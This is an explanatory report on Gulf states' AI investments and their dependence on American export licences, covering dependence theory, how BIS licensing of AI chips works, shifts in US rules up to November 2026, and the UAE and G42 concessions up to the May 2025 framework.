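# Gulf AI investment and American export licences: what money buys and what it does not

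## What are the Gulf states buying, and what would it mean to depend on a supplier?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are oil and gas monarchies on the Persian Gulf whose governments have made artificial intelligence (AI) a national investment programme. Their state-owned funds and companies finance data centres at home and abroad, buy shares in American AI developers, and order the specialised chips that AI runs on. Most of those chips, and most of the strongest AI models, come from American companies, and American law lets the US government require a licence before either reaches a foreign customer. A Gulf state can therefore pay for chips and build the data centre to house them, and still have to wait for the US government to approve the shipment. This spending could make the three countries less dependent on foreign suppliers or more so, and any government that buys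 access to AI faces the same question.

### The parts of frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of text, computer code and images, using many thousands of chips together for weeks or months, and then needs more chips to run the finished model when people ask it questions. This computing capacity is called compute. The chips are useless without a data centre to cool them, electricity, a model worth running and engineers who can coordinate thousands of processors. According to a report from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, a country that lacks any one of these cannot compete seriously, however much it has of the others.

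Chips are the tightest constraint. Justin Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, writes that the Californian company Nvidia has nearly a monopoly on AI compute and sold more than $200 billion of chips in 2025. Ilan Zalayat (2026), in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, names AMD, also American, as the only other firm able to supply chips fit for training large models. He does not count Google, another American company, which trains its models on chips it designs itself. These companies design chips but pay others to manufacture them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC relies on Dutch lithography machines and on memory that comes mostly from South Korea. The main alternative to the American companies is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. Using 2025 figures, the Middle East Institute judged that Huawei's newest chip was a generation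 behind the American ones and that China could not yet make enough advanced chips to equip very large sites abroad.

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Alexander puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $10–20 billion or more. He cites an estimate that the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, some 15 gigawatts. Estimates of the world total differ about threefold, depending on what they count, but the Gulf's share is small in all of them. At the end of 2024 the whole region had about one gigawatt of data centre capacity built or under construction, most of it for ordinary cloud computing.

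Electricity is the part that the Gulf can supply itself. Alexander reports that in October 2025 Saudi Arabia awarded a solar project at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour and a wind project at 1.3. Heat offsets some of this advantage, since Gulf data centres draw about 1.8 units of power for every unit that reaches the computers, against a world average of 1.54. Still, the six Gulf monarchies generated about 756 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to the Middle East Institute. Abu Dhabi's planned five-gigawatt campus, which is to include the Stargate UAE cluster for OpenAI, would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full load, or 6% of the 2023 total.

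The leading models come from a few American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Customers normally use them over the internet, on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and never hold a copy. But anyone with suitable hardware can download and run open-weight models, and Saudi and Emirati institutions have built some of their own.

Zalayat calls the shortage of skilled people acute and warns that foreign experts may leave in a crisis. Alexander, by contrast, points out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia together have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, well above their share of the world's population, and that the UAE attracted 6% of the 208,000 international moves in one consultancy's survey of talent. Both can be right, since people who came for a job can leave when conditions change.

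### The buyers and their reasons

In the UAE, the money and the decisions come from Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of its ruler, formed the AI company G42 there in 2018 to build data centres, models and applications. In 2024, when AI required more capital than a private company could provide, G42 and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, set up MGX to invest in the whole sector. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX (The National, 2026) and, according to Zalayat, oversees the country's intelligence services.

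Saudi Arabia started later and concentrated its effort in one company, Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched in May 2025. Zalayat compares Humain's design with that of Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, which runs Saudi oil from end to end. Aramco has since acquired 49% of Humain, and the PIF owns the other 51% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Qatar has moved more slowly. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), buys stakes in foreign AI companies and in December 2025 launched a national AI infrastructure company, Qai. Zalayat expected Qatar to reach half a gigawatt at most by 2030, but Alexander thinks Qai's $20 billion venture with the investment firm Brookfield implies several gigawatts.

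The most obvious motive is income. The three ruling families tax little and use oil and gas revenue to pay for jobs, welfare and subsidies, and they expect demand for both fuels to decline. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said, "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data." The families also want the standing that oil once gave them, and hope to get it by having industries abroad rely on Gulf computing as they relied on Gulf crude.

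The Gulf states also have a less obvious motive, which is security. Zalayat traces it to 2019, when Iran attacked Saudi oil facilities and the United States did not respond. Gulf rulers concluded that oil wells no longer guaranteed American protection, and hoped that data centres American companies relied on would. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 roughly tested that idea, as Iran retaliated against American-operated data centres in the Gulf, among many other targets. Even so, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing and that Humain described its own plans, for more than six gigawatts, as on schedule.

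The three governments also want what Zalayat calls "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the whole chain, from capital to stored data, with as little reliance on foreign states and companies as possible. They are pursuing this aim with imported hardware, so it fits awkwardly with what they are buying.

### Money pledged and money spent

Headline figures for Gulf AI spending mix rulers' promises, investors' commitments to funds, loans and actual payments. The largest figure is the $3 trillion or more that the three rulers promised President Trump in 2025 for investment in the American economy, with an emphasis on AI. Alexander puts capital outflows from all six Gulf monarchies at $313 billion in 2024. At that rate, the pledge would equal more than nine years of the region's total capital outflows.

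Commitments to a fund are firmer, but they are not yet spending either. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion and had invested in 14 companies through it. Some of that money comes from outside the Gulf. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, stresses how far the fund draws on outside investors. The sums are smaller for deals closer to construction. TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes two November agreements between Humain and a Saudi infrastructure fund.

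| Item | Amount | Kind of money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi, Emirati and Qatari investment in the US economy | over $3 trillion | rulers' pledge, for "the coming years" | Zalayat |
| MGX in French data centres | up to $60 billion | reported plan | Alexander |
| MGX's first fund | $49 billion | investors' commitments, partly invested | Varghese |
| Qai and Brookfield in Qatar | $20 billion | announced joint venture | Alexander |
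| Saudi stake of 1.2% in xAI, an American developer | $3 billion | paid, January 2026 | Alexander |
| Aramco's cash for Humain | about $2.6 billion | due during 2026 under a completed deal | Abdel Azim |
| Financing for Humain's first 250 megawatts | $1.2 billion | financing agreement, January 2026 | Alexander |
| Further financing for Humain | up to $667 million | financing agreements, November 2026 | TradeArabia |

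Outsiders cannot total what the Gulf funds have paid for shares in AI companies, because none of the funds publishes the size of its individual investments. In early 2026, Alexander estimated that Gulf holdings in the major AI firms were worth tens of billions of dollars. That figure includes gains in share price, so the funds paid less.

Delivered physical capacity also falls short of plans. Humain aims for three gigawatts by 2030. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an October addition of 84 megawatts, less than 3% of that target, and 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

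These sums are large for any government but less impressive to a chip seller with other customers. The American companies Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together planned about $650 billion in capital spending for 2026 alone.

### Why the richer party can be the weaker one

A country's dependence on a supplier is what it would still lose if the supplier cut it off and it switched to the best substitute. Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold something it would find hard to replace. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is about the link between the two. The book went almost unnoticed at first but, as Barry Eichengreen explains, has come back into use.

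Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade adds to national power. Through the "supply effect", imports strengthen a country by providing goods it needs, especially in war. Through the "influence effect", a country gains power over its partner because the partner would suffer if the trade stopped. His leading case was Nazi Germany's trade with the small economies of south-eastern Europe. Germany was their main customer, but each of them accounted for little of Germany's trade, so a stoppage could do them serious harm while barely affecting Germany. A country stands to lose what it gains from trade, and influence comes from the difference between the two sides' losses. Hirschman also considered how long and painful it would be to adjust, since a country that can find new suppliers within a month is not very vulnerable to losing the old ones.

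Wealth has little to do with dependence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Richland has savings of $900 billion and Chipland has $100 billion. Each year Richland pays Chipland $10 billion for chips and earns $18 billion from services that run on them, a gain of $8 billion. If Chipland stopped selling, Richland would spend the same $10 billion on inferior chips from elsewhere and earn $12 billion, so its gain would fall to $2 billion. Chipland makes a profit of $4 billion on the sale. If Richland stopped buying, customers on Chipland's waiting list would take nine-tenths of the chips at the same price, so Chipland would lose only about $0.4 billion of that profit.

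| $ billion a year | Richland (buyer) | Chipland (seller) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain while trade continues | 8 | 4 |
| Gain from the best alternative | 2 | 3.6 |
| Loss if trade stops | 6 | 0.4 |

Suppose Chipland's government now demands that Richland end a partnership with a third country. The partnership is worth $3 billion a year to Richland, but refusing would cost it $6 billion a year, so Richland does better to give way if it believes the threat. It could threaten in return to stop buying, but that would cost Richland $6 billion a year and Chipland only $0.4 billion. The $900 billion is not part of either calculation.

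Richland's savings would let it bear the loss for a very long time, where a poor country might have to yield within weeks, and it could use that time and money to build a substitute. A larger order would make matters worse. If Richland doubled its purchases on the same terms, its own loss from a stoppage would rise to $12 billion and Chipland's to only $0.8 billion. A better substitute or an end to Chipland's waiting list would help far more. If the other chips let Richland earn $16 billion, a stoppage would cost it $2 billion and it could refuse the demand. If Chipland had no waiting list, it would stand to lose its whole $4 billion.

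The real case is harder to judge, partly because the American government makes the threat to block a shipment, but Nvidia would lose the revenue. The Middle East Institute sees the need as mutual, since the United States wants Gulf electricity and capital to expand its own AI capacity. That claim concerns the seller's column in the table, and its strength depends on how easily American firms could find power and money elsewhere.

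### When every route passes through the same point

On Hirschman's reasoning, the natural defence is to spread trade over many partners. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why that may not be enough. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs through which most traffic passes. This can happen without planning, because firms join the network that others already use, and each newcomer makes it more useful to the next and harder to leave. A state with legal authority over a hub can then collect information about its users (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

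To use a hub against other states, a state needs both authority over the hub's territory and domestic laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both watch other states and cut them off through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, the United States could watch other states but had no domestic institutions for cutting them off. For AI chips, it has such an institution in export licensing.

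One of Abu Dhabi's own projects shows the difference from simple two-country dependence. MGX is a partner in a very large AI campus in France with Mistral, the leading French developer, and Nvidia. A buyer that moves its work there from an American data centre diversifies away from American data-centre operators but still depends on Nvidia for chips.

The theory may not fully apply here. Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, and offer only anecdotal evidence that their argument extends to supply chains. They exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the scholars they were answering, expected lopsided networks to even out as rival hubs appeared. Huawei's chips are the obvious candidate for such a rival.

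### Three tests of dependence

Whether a particular purchase leaves the buyer exposed depends on facts that one can look up or estimate. The first is who can stop the supply. This includes the seller and any government or company whose refusal would be enough by itself, including those that a seller in a third country depends on.

If supply were cut off, a model that runs on its developer's servers abroad could become unavailable the same day. A halt in chip exports would take effect more slowly, because chips already in a Gulf data centre can keep computing after Washington refuses the next shipment. Their owner would fall behind over years as newer models need newer hardware.

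The last test is what the buyer would use instead, because that determines how much it would lose. In the invented example, better substitute chips cut the buyer's loss from $6 billion a year to $2 billion, which led it to refuse rather than give way. A substitute passes this test only if it works well enough, is available in sufficient quantity, and does not need permission from the government that stopped the original supply.

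## How does an American export licence work, and why does it give Washington leverage?

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a named foreign recipient, usually with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses it. BIS also writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine when an exporter needs a licence.

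### One shipment to Abu Dhabi

Suppose a cloud company in Abu Dhabi orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips, from an American supplier in January 2026. The supplier, not the cloud company, applies for the export licence.

The supplier starts by classifying the goods. Each kind of controlled product has a code. The most powerful AI chips are 3A090.a, computers containing them are 4A090.a, and some servers have related codes with a ".z" in them. Building a chip into a server does not free it from control, since all these items count as "advanced computing items" in BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). A chip's place on the list depends mainly on a score known as total processing performance (TPP):

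TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, well above the 4,800 that puts a data-centre chip in the top category. BIS controls chips by score rather than by product name, so the rule automatically covers each new, faster chip.

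Licensing also depends on the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, which determine the licensing exemptions a country's buyers can use. Group A:5 is one of the least restrictive, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026). The D groups reflect specific American concerns: D:1 covers national security, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In January 2026 the UAE was in D:3 and D:4, as BIS recorded in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS was requiring licences for AI chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the servers needed a licence because the UAE was in D:4, a group meant for missile technology. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are also in D:4.

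The supplier must also identify the end user, the company or body that will use the servers, and say what the servers are for. BIS checks the parties against its lists of restricted companies and looks at where their parent companies are headquartered. A cloud company is hard to check because its customers use the chips over the internet and may change from month to month. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from passing American goods to others through the country's ports and airports.

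BIS estimates that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, but the review takes much longer. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can each examine the application and object to it, and disputes go up through a series of committees, in principle as far as the President. Officials may also check the buyer on site or seek assurances from the buyer's government, which makes a company's order for servers a matter between two governments. The EAR set a 90-day limit for the whole process, but time spent on these checks and assurances does not count towards it.

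If BIS approves, the licence covers stated goods, quantities and recipients, normally lasts four years, and usually carries conditions. These can be detailed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on certain chips for China, limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register text. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exports must not take manufacturing capacity away from American orders. A licence for Abu Dhabi would have different terms, but BIS has the same freedom to choose them.

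US oversight continues after delivery. The supplier reports the shipment in a government database and keeps records for five years, and the licence conditions may require further reports on where the servers are and who uses them. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice.

### Why the rules follow the chip abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and other companies assemble many of the servers outside the United States. A server could go from an Asian factory to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States, and the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would still apply.

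Washington has leverage partly because the rules still apply to an item after its first sale. If the Abu Dhabi company sells its servers to a firm in Oman (a re-export) or to another firm in Abu Dhabi (an in-country transfer), that sale may need its own licence.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR can also cover an item made abroad if it comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant that depends on them. Chip factories rely on American design software and equipment, so a buyer cannot avoid the rule by ordering from a factory in another country. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley of the Washington Institute, a think tank, note in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024) that such a rule can reach products with even tiny amounts of American content. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*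 widened this reach again in December 2024.

Since 19 November 2026 BIS has also restricted whom some data centres can serve with chips they already own. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) applies to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. A data centre that starts doing so after receiving its chips needs a new licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres.

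### How controls on China reached the Gulf

The controls originally targeted China, not the Gulf states. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese buyers could still get chips just below the limits and combine them, or obtain restricted chips through other countries.

BIS tried to close both routes a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule redrew the technical limits, and from 17 November 2023 it required licences for AI chips going to countries in groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5, apart from a few close partners. This brought in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Dent and Rumley describe the added countries as ones Washington thought likely to pass the technology on to China. From the same date, companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent needed a licence wherever they were.

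Separate licences for every shipment did not suit companies building large data centres. In autumn 2024 BIS therefore let data centres in some countries apply to become "validated end users". As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains, a data centre that met strict requirements in advance could receive chips under a general authorisation. The scheme would save time, but it also shifted American scrutiny from individual shipments to the data centre and its operators.

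In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the top AI chips everywhere in the world but softened the requirement for some countries. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, while countries under an arms embargo were shut out. Every other country, including the three Gulf states, Poland and Switzerland, had a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, the full cap would draw about 70 megawatts, while the Stargate UAE cluster alone is meant to draw a gigawatt. Data centres run by companies that BIS had specially approved could exceed the cap, so the rule would have pushed large Gulf projects towards American operators or close American supervision.

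On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials said it would have burdened American companies and demoted dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

### Eighteen months of access without a right to it

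The worldwide licence requirement remained in the EAR after that announcement, though many people thought it had gone. BIS had issued a press release and told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. A replacement rule reached the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026, and BIS withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

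In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. These findings changed little in practice because, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. Still, a company shipping chips to Poland without a licence was relying on an official's instruction to subordinates not to enforce the rule.

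On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on what that instruction covered. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever they were located. Data centres already using such chips could continue "until further notice from BIS". The UAE rule of July 2026 then restated that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement only for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions, and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

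The Gulf states gained nothing from this leniency, because they were in D:4. Malaysia and Brazil benefited until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally repealed the worldwide requirement and, in the same rule, imposed a new one on Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The table leaves out buyers with a Chinese parent company and the UAE, which has had its own rule since July 2026.

| Did a top AI chip need a licence? | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Malaysia, Brazil | Poland, Switzerland |
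|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | No general requirement | No | No |
| From 17 November 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| May 2025 to November 2026, on paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May 2025 to November 2026, as enforced | Yes | No | No |
| From 19 November 2026 | Yes | Yes, unless for a US-headquartered company | No |

The repeal put countries such as Poland on somewhat firmer legal ground, since they had previously relied on BIS not enforcing a requirement. But the November rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add them or any other country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

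BIS has also shown that it may later reinterpret old rules, even if a company relied on official silence at the time. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access.

### Where the leverage comes from

Much of Washington's power comes from its discretion over licences, which lets it influence a buyer without refusing anything. No foreign company has a right to a licence, and the standard for granting one is US national security and foreign policy, which can cover almost anything a buyer's government does. BIS can set a presumption of denial for some applications and judge others case by case, and it can move a country from one treatment to the other, as it did for certain chips bound for China in January 2026. It is also not always clear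 whom a buyer must persuade. In its press statement, BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which issues export licences.

The conditions attached to a licence give Washington influence after it has approved a sale. Some, such as guards and locked server rooms, protect the chips themselves. Others concern the recipient country's foreign relations. Dent and Rumley recommended in 2024 that Washington use chip exports to limit recipients' ties with China, and the UAE's deals with Washington followed much the same logic. A buyer that breaks a condition risks its next licence as well as its current one, so BIS can enforce the conditions without having an inspector in every building.

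Licences also expire, and BIS can then ask for more than it did the first time, when the buyer has already built a data centre around the chips. Even under the generous July 2026 rule for the UAE, the approvals of G42 and its subsidiary Core42 end on 6 April 2027.

Delay costs a builder money even if BIS grants the licence. Suppose a Malaysian-owned company has borrowed $1 billion at 7% to build a data centre and expects 10,000 chips in November 2026. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, and the chips needed a licence from 19 November. If the supplier applies that day and BIS uses the full 90 days, the decision comes on 17 February 2027. By then the company has paid about $17 million in interest on an empty building. At a rent of $3 an hour for each chip, it has also missed $65 million in revenue. Some of that revenue is only postponed, since the chips will run for years once they arrive,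 but the first customers may have gone elsewhere and newer chips will be three months closer to release.

An early count suggests that such losses are real, though it does not isolate delay. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which published the figure 16 days after the rule took effect. The figure covers the whole market, not just the Gulf, and measures the value of the affected business rather than lost profit.

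The other forms of leverage remain effective because the buyer keeps needing new chips. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and does twice as much work with the same electricity. By 2030, a data centre that stopped buying in 2026 would do a quarter as much work per megawatt as a rival that kept up, and few customers would pay much for its old chips. The November rule relies on this. It gives a data centre already serving large Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence, and one that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". If BIS can withhold replacement machines, it does not need control over those already installed.

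Finally, the rules can change almost overnight. Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear comments before a rule takes effect. The same law exempts them from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. BIS invited comments on the November rule for 60 days, but only after it had taken effect. Changes that help buyers can be just as quick. The July rule for the UAE took effect on 10 July, four days before its formal publication.

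Companies sometimes have to plan from one short suspension of a rule to the next. In September 2025 BIS expanded its restrictions on listed foreign companies to cover their affiliates, and in November it suspended that change for a year. On the day the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it by two months, to 10 January 2027.

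### How far the leverage goes

This power is probably smaller than it looks, because every refusal costs an American company a sale. Dent and Rumley warned that Gulf governments might resent strict conditions as an infringement of their sovereignty and turn to other suppliers, possibly China, which often sets fewer conditions. If enough buyers did so, the United States would lose both the revenue and the ability to threaten them. Each use of the threat would also give other buyers a reason to prepare for the next one. The Trump administration used part of this argument against the Diffusion Rule.

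The cost in lost sales looks modest for now. A seller with a waiting list can sell the chips from a refused order to somebody else, like Chipland in the invented example. BIS's conditions for China suggest that chips are still scarce, because they are meant to stop exports from taking factory capacity away from American customers. BIS has also preserved some sales by exempting chips going to companies with an American headquarters or parent from the new requirement for the five added countries, subject to reporting. Nvidia can therefore still sell to an American cloud company in Malaysia when a Malaysian rival has to wait. Malaysia may end up with as many chips as before, but its own companies will own fewer of them. If the shortage ended, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby against refusals.

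Two years after Dent and Rumley's warning, the Gulf's main AI companies had not turned away from American chips. Humain was adding Nvidia capacity in October 2026. This is some evidence that strict controls don't drive buyers away, but weak evidence about the long run. Huawei's chips were behind and in short supply, so the Gulf companies may have stayed because they had no better supplier. A country preparing to switch suppliers would also keep buying American chips until its alternative was ready. It is too soon to judge how the five countries added in November will respond.

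Leaks are a more serious weakness. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That exceeds all the data centre capacity the Gulf had built or was building at the end of 2024. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, argued that the May guidance exposed an earlier failure to regulate sales to Chinese companies abroad (FDD, 2026). If China can obtain so many chips despite the controls, a licence refusal hurts it less than the rules suggest.

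A Gulf state cannot easily rely on smuggling in the same way. Smugglers can spread chips across many small buyers and false addresses, but a campus that draws a gigawatt is visible from space and depends on its suppliers for repairs and software. Smuggling may even hurt the Gulf, because it gives Washington a reason to demand more from the countries that chips might pass through. In the November rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion by their companies with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse place in the Country Groups.

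Washington has yielded most clearly to pressure from parties it could not ignore. According to Morrison Foerster, it retreated from the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The rule had set a cap on more than a hundred countries at once, which gave them and Nvidia a common grievance. Licensing one country at a time, which survived the retreat, creates no such coalition. When BIS extended its restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies in 2025, China responded by tightening its own controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and cannot quickly obtain elsewhere. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures.

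## What did the UAE concede to obtain chips between 2023 and early 2026?

When the United States extended its licence requirement for AI chips to the UAE in November 2023, G42 was already bargaining with Washington over its ties to China. Over the next two and a half years, G42 and the Emirati government gave up Chinese suppliers and shareholdings, accepted American operators for most of the planned computing capacity, and tied Emirati investment in the United States to chip deliveries. In return, G42 had permission by March 2026 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, probably a tenth or less of what a one-gigawatt site needs.

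### G42 leaves China, more or less

G42 had built its business with Chinese partners. Confino reported in *'We cannot work with both sides'* (2023) that Huawei supplied it with servers and other data centre equipment, and that G42 had business ties with the genetics company BGI and owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials feared that China was using these relationships for espionage and that G42 might pass on American technology.

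According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 reached an understanding with BIS in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. Neither G42 nor BIS published the terms. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not "work with both sides" and announced that it would phase out Huawei hardware.

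On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reports that five weeks later he welcomed the news that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Peng said G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed any physical presence in China.

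After the sale, G42's China holdings remained within Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire. In July 2024, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, had taken over management of G42's China-focused fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversaw both G42 and Lunate. Because the understanding with BIS was secret, outsiders could not tell whether the transfer broke it.

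Removing the hardware was a more substantial concession. G42 "ripped out" its Chinese equipment under pressure from the Biden administration, according to Reuters reporting in The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. But the concession covered only G42, and Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business were still active in the UAE in mid-2025.

G42's promise to leave China first helped it avoid punishment. The company received no licence with the promise, but it gained better access to American technology in 2024.

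### Microsoft buys in

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies promised to support a $1 billion fund for training software developers (Microsoft (2024)).

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, which drafted it in close consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards in areas including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer screening. Washington thus gained a private company that could enforce its rules. If G42 broke them, Microsoft would have a contractual claim against it and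 a strong reason to act, since its own export licences were at risk.

G42 gave up some of its independence, through the board seat, the contract and the move to a foreign company's cloud. It is hard to say that the UAE also paid in money, because this time the money went from America to Abu Dhabi. Microsoft later put its total planned spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including the stake in G42 and more than $10 billion on data centres.

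The Biden administration was divided over the result. At a public event in June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would fully separate from China, and members of Congress wanted an assessment of its Chinese ties before the deal went further.

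The UAE then received chips, mostly under licences issued to Microsoft. Under Biden, Microsoft obtained licences to install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, in the UAE. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) revealed one of these approvals in December 2024, for a site that Microsoft operated. Reuters reported in GDN Online that the licence required Microsoft to restrict access to the site. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) adds that G42 obtained some licences of its own in 2024.

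These concessions did not give G42 a lasting right to buy chips. In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the Diffusion Rule, which capped the UAE's purchases. New officials then took over in Washington, and G42 had to win their trust from the beginning.

### The framework of May 2025

In March 2025, during a visit to Washington by Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE offered the Trump administration a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is an average of $140 billion a year, nearly half of what all six Gulf monarchies together sent abroad in 2024. According to the White House, the UAE's existing direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023. The UAE did not break the pledge down into projects.

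The United States and the UAE announced their AI agreement on 15 May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, signed a document meant to manage chip exports, security and access to technology, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S. & U.A.E Ambassadors Detail Outcomes and Encourage Momentum*. The governments did not publish the text, so accounts of its contents rely on official summaries and leaks.

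The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025)). G42 would build the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt, but American companies would operate the data centres. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers could use the computing capacity, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Lutnick named Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as examples of acceptable operators (The National (2025)).

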